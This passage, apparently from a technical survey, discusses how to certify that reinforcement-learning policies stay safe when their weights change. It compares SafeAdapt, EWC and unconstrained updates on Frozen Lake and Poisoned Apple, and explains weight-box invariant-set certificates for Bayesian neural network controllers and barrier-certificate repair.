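In the Frozen Lake experiment, the new task moves the holes, and the policy's input includes a task indicator. The second environment, Poisoned Apple, is a 5-by-5 grid where a safe apple is worth 1 point and a poisoned one is worth −1 and counts as unsafe. Its new task rearranges the apples, and the policy gets no task indicator. The table gives averages over ten runs with different random seeds.

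| Environment | Policy | Critical states handled safely | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | before the update | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake | unconstrained update | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | before the update | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
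| Poisoned Apple | unconstrained update | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, all three updates solved the new task, but only SafeAdapt stayed safe on the old one in every run. If the old task used the standard map, the figure of 0.88 means the unconstrained policy chose wrongly in one of the eight critical cells. That one error was enough to end nine of the ten runs in a hole. The EWC figures are consistent with five runs having one bad cell each, with the agent's route avoiding the bad cell in one of those runs. Anisimov and colleagues list only one strength for the EWC penalty, so a stronger penalty might have preserved more safety on the old task.

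In Poisoned Apple, none of the agents ate a poisoned apple on the old task after the update. The methods differ only in the critical-state measure, because agents trained with EWC or without constraints would choose unsafe actions in some states they didn't reach. This would matter if they started somewhere else. SafeAdapt kept its agent safe, but the agent's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unconstrained training.

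The task indicator may have made Frozen Lake easier. If the indicator is 0 for the old task, the weights leading from it have no effect on that task, so they can change freely to suit the new one. But Poisoned Apple has no indicator, and SafeAdapt still matched the unconstrained method on the new task.

The team also tested larger lakes with a different arrangement of holes, keeping the network and training settings the same. SafeAdapt made no unsafe choice in any critical state at any size, whereas policies trained without constraints acted safely in only about half of these states. SafeAdapt's reward on the new task was 1.00 on the 4×4 and 6×6 lakes and 0.88 on the 8×8 lake, where both other methods scored 1.00. A mean of 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.33 fits one failure in eight runs. Ten runs that each scored 0 or 1 could not average 0.88, so some 8×8 runs may be missing. The failure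 could mean that the box contained no policy that solves the new task, or that training didn't find one.

### Safety over unlimited time

Listing states is impossible when positions and speeds vary continuously. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) certifies boxes of weights for such systems, but it requires known dynamics, meaning the function f that gives the next state from the current state and the action. Its policies are Bayesian neural networks with normally distributed weights, so extreme weights and extreme actions are rare but always possible. Almost any such policy is therefore unsafe unless something limits the weights.

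The team puts a box T around the average weights, allowing each weight to differ from its average by at most ε, and looks for a set I of system states with three properties:

- I contains every possible starting state.
- I contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in I, any network in T leads to a next state that is also in I.

The system starts in I and each step keeps it there, so it never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. This holds even if the policy draws new weights from T at every step.

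For example, suppose the state is a position x and a policy with one weight w chooses the action −wx, so that the next position is (1 − w)x. The system starts between −0.6 and 0.6, and positions 1.2 or more from zero are unsafe. If w lies between 0 and 2, the position never moves further from zero, so the interval from −0.6 to 0.6 can serve as I. If w = 2.1, each step multiplies the position by −1.1. Starting from 0.6, the system first becomes unsafe at the eighth step, so a seven-step simulation would not reach an unsafe position.

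For realistic policies, a second neural network represents I by giving positive values to states inside it and negative values to states outside. After this network has been trained on sampled states, a verifier searches for a violation of any of the three properties. Any violation it finds becomes a new training example, and the cycle repeats. If the verifier proves that none exists, the certificate is complete. The method then tries a larger ε, starting from the set it has just found.

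The verifier can treat the box of weights exactly. Let z be the list of values leaving a hidden layer, none of them negative, and let a unit in the next layer have average weights m and average bias b. The unit's input can then be any number from (m − ε)·z + b − ε to (m + ε)·z + b + ε. Both limits are linear in z, so the verifier can use the hidden values as unknowns in place of the weights. This works because each unit has its own weights and a violation involves only one state at a time. Checking an error rate over a dataset would require the same weights for every example, which brings back the products of weights that make such checks harder.

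Lechner and colleagues tested policies with 16 hidden units on three simulated systems. The table shows the largest ε they certified, in standard deviations (σ) of the weights, and the computing time.

| System | Only the later weights vary | All weights vary |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2σ, 760 s | 0.5σ, 96 s |
| Pendulum balanced upright | 2σ, 40 s | 1.5σ, 877 s |
| Avoiding an approaching intruder | 2σ, 154 s | 1.5σ, 225 s |

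These searches began with extra training states labelled by simulation, and both intruder searches failed without these states. Five of the six searches also failed when they did not learn from violations.

Once a box is certified, the policy discards any draw of weights that falls outside it. For the pendulum with only the later weights varying, about 45% of draws would fall inside the box. With all 65 weights and biases varying by up to 1.5σ, only about one draw in 11,000 would. Because the weights are independent, redrawing only those that fall outside their intervals gives the same distribution with little computation.

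Lechner and colleagues also outline, but do not test, a training method that clips the average weights to the certified box after each gradient step and then computes a new box. The method is similar to SafeAdapt, but it is meant to improve a policy on one task rather than adapt it to another.

*Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different problem, in which the Bayesian network predicts how the environment will behave. It gives a lower bound on the probability that the predicted path reaches a goal while avoiding unsafe states.

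### Invariant states and invariant specifications

In control theory, an invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. In the term "locally invariant domain", "invariant" instead means that the specification continues to hold as the weights vary within the domain.

| | Invariant set of states | Certified region of weights |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the system's state, at every time step | the network's weights, at every update |
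| What remains true | the state is in the set | the network meets the specification |
| What prevents an exit | the dynamics under the policy | projection, applied by the user |

Stability over time and robustness to weight changes do not imply each other. A controller may keep a pendulum upright forever, yet a slight change to the controller's weights may let the pendulum fall. A classifier can have a certified region even though it has no dynamics.

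Barrier certificates are a common way to prove that a set of states is invariant. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, define one as a function B that is at most 0 on starting states and positive on unsafe states, and satisfies

B(next state) ≤ λB(current state)

for a constant λ between 0 and 1, whenever the current state is not unsafe. If B is at most 0 now, it is at most 0 at the next step and at every later one. The proof depends on one particular policy, so it may fail after any update to the weights.

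The certificate of Lechner and colleagues combines the two ideas, since its set I is invariant for every network in the box T:

f(x, π_θ′(x)) ∈ I for every x in I and every θ′ in T

where π_θ′(x) is the action that the network with weights θ′ chooses in state x. SafeAdapt fits the same formula, with I consisting of every state that is not itself unsafe. That choice explains why it needs a safe action in every critical state. Lechner and colleagues search for a smaller I, which can leave out a car that is going too fast to stop, provided the system never gets into that state. In return, they have to know the dynamics and find the set.

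Requiring one set I for all the networks can also rule out boxes that would be safe in practice. If the weights change only between episodes, each network could have its own invariant set. A common set is needed when the weights may change during an episode, as in a controller that learns while it runs.

A new obstacle can invalidate either kind of certificate. Lv and colleagues repair the barrier function, and if necessary the policy, only in the area around the obstacle. With five new obstacles, they restored safety on all four of their test systems. The repairs took tens of seconds on average and reduced the reward by 16.2%. With SafeAdapt, a new hole adds entries to the list of critical states, and the existing box remains certified only if every policy in it also acts safely in those states.
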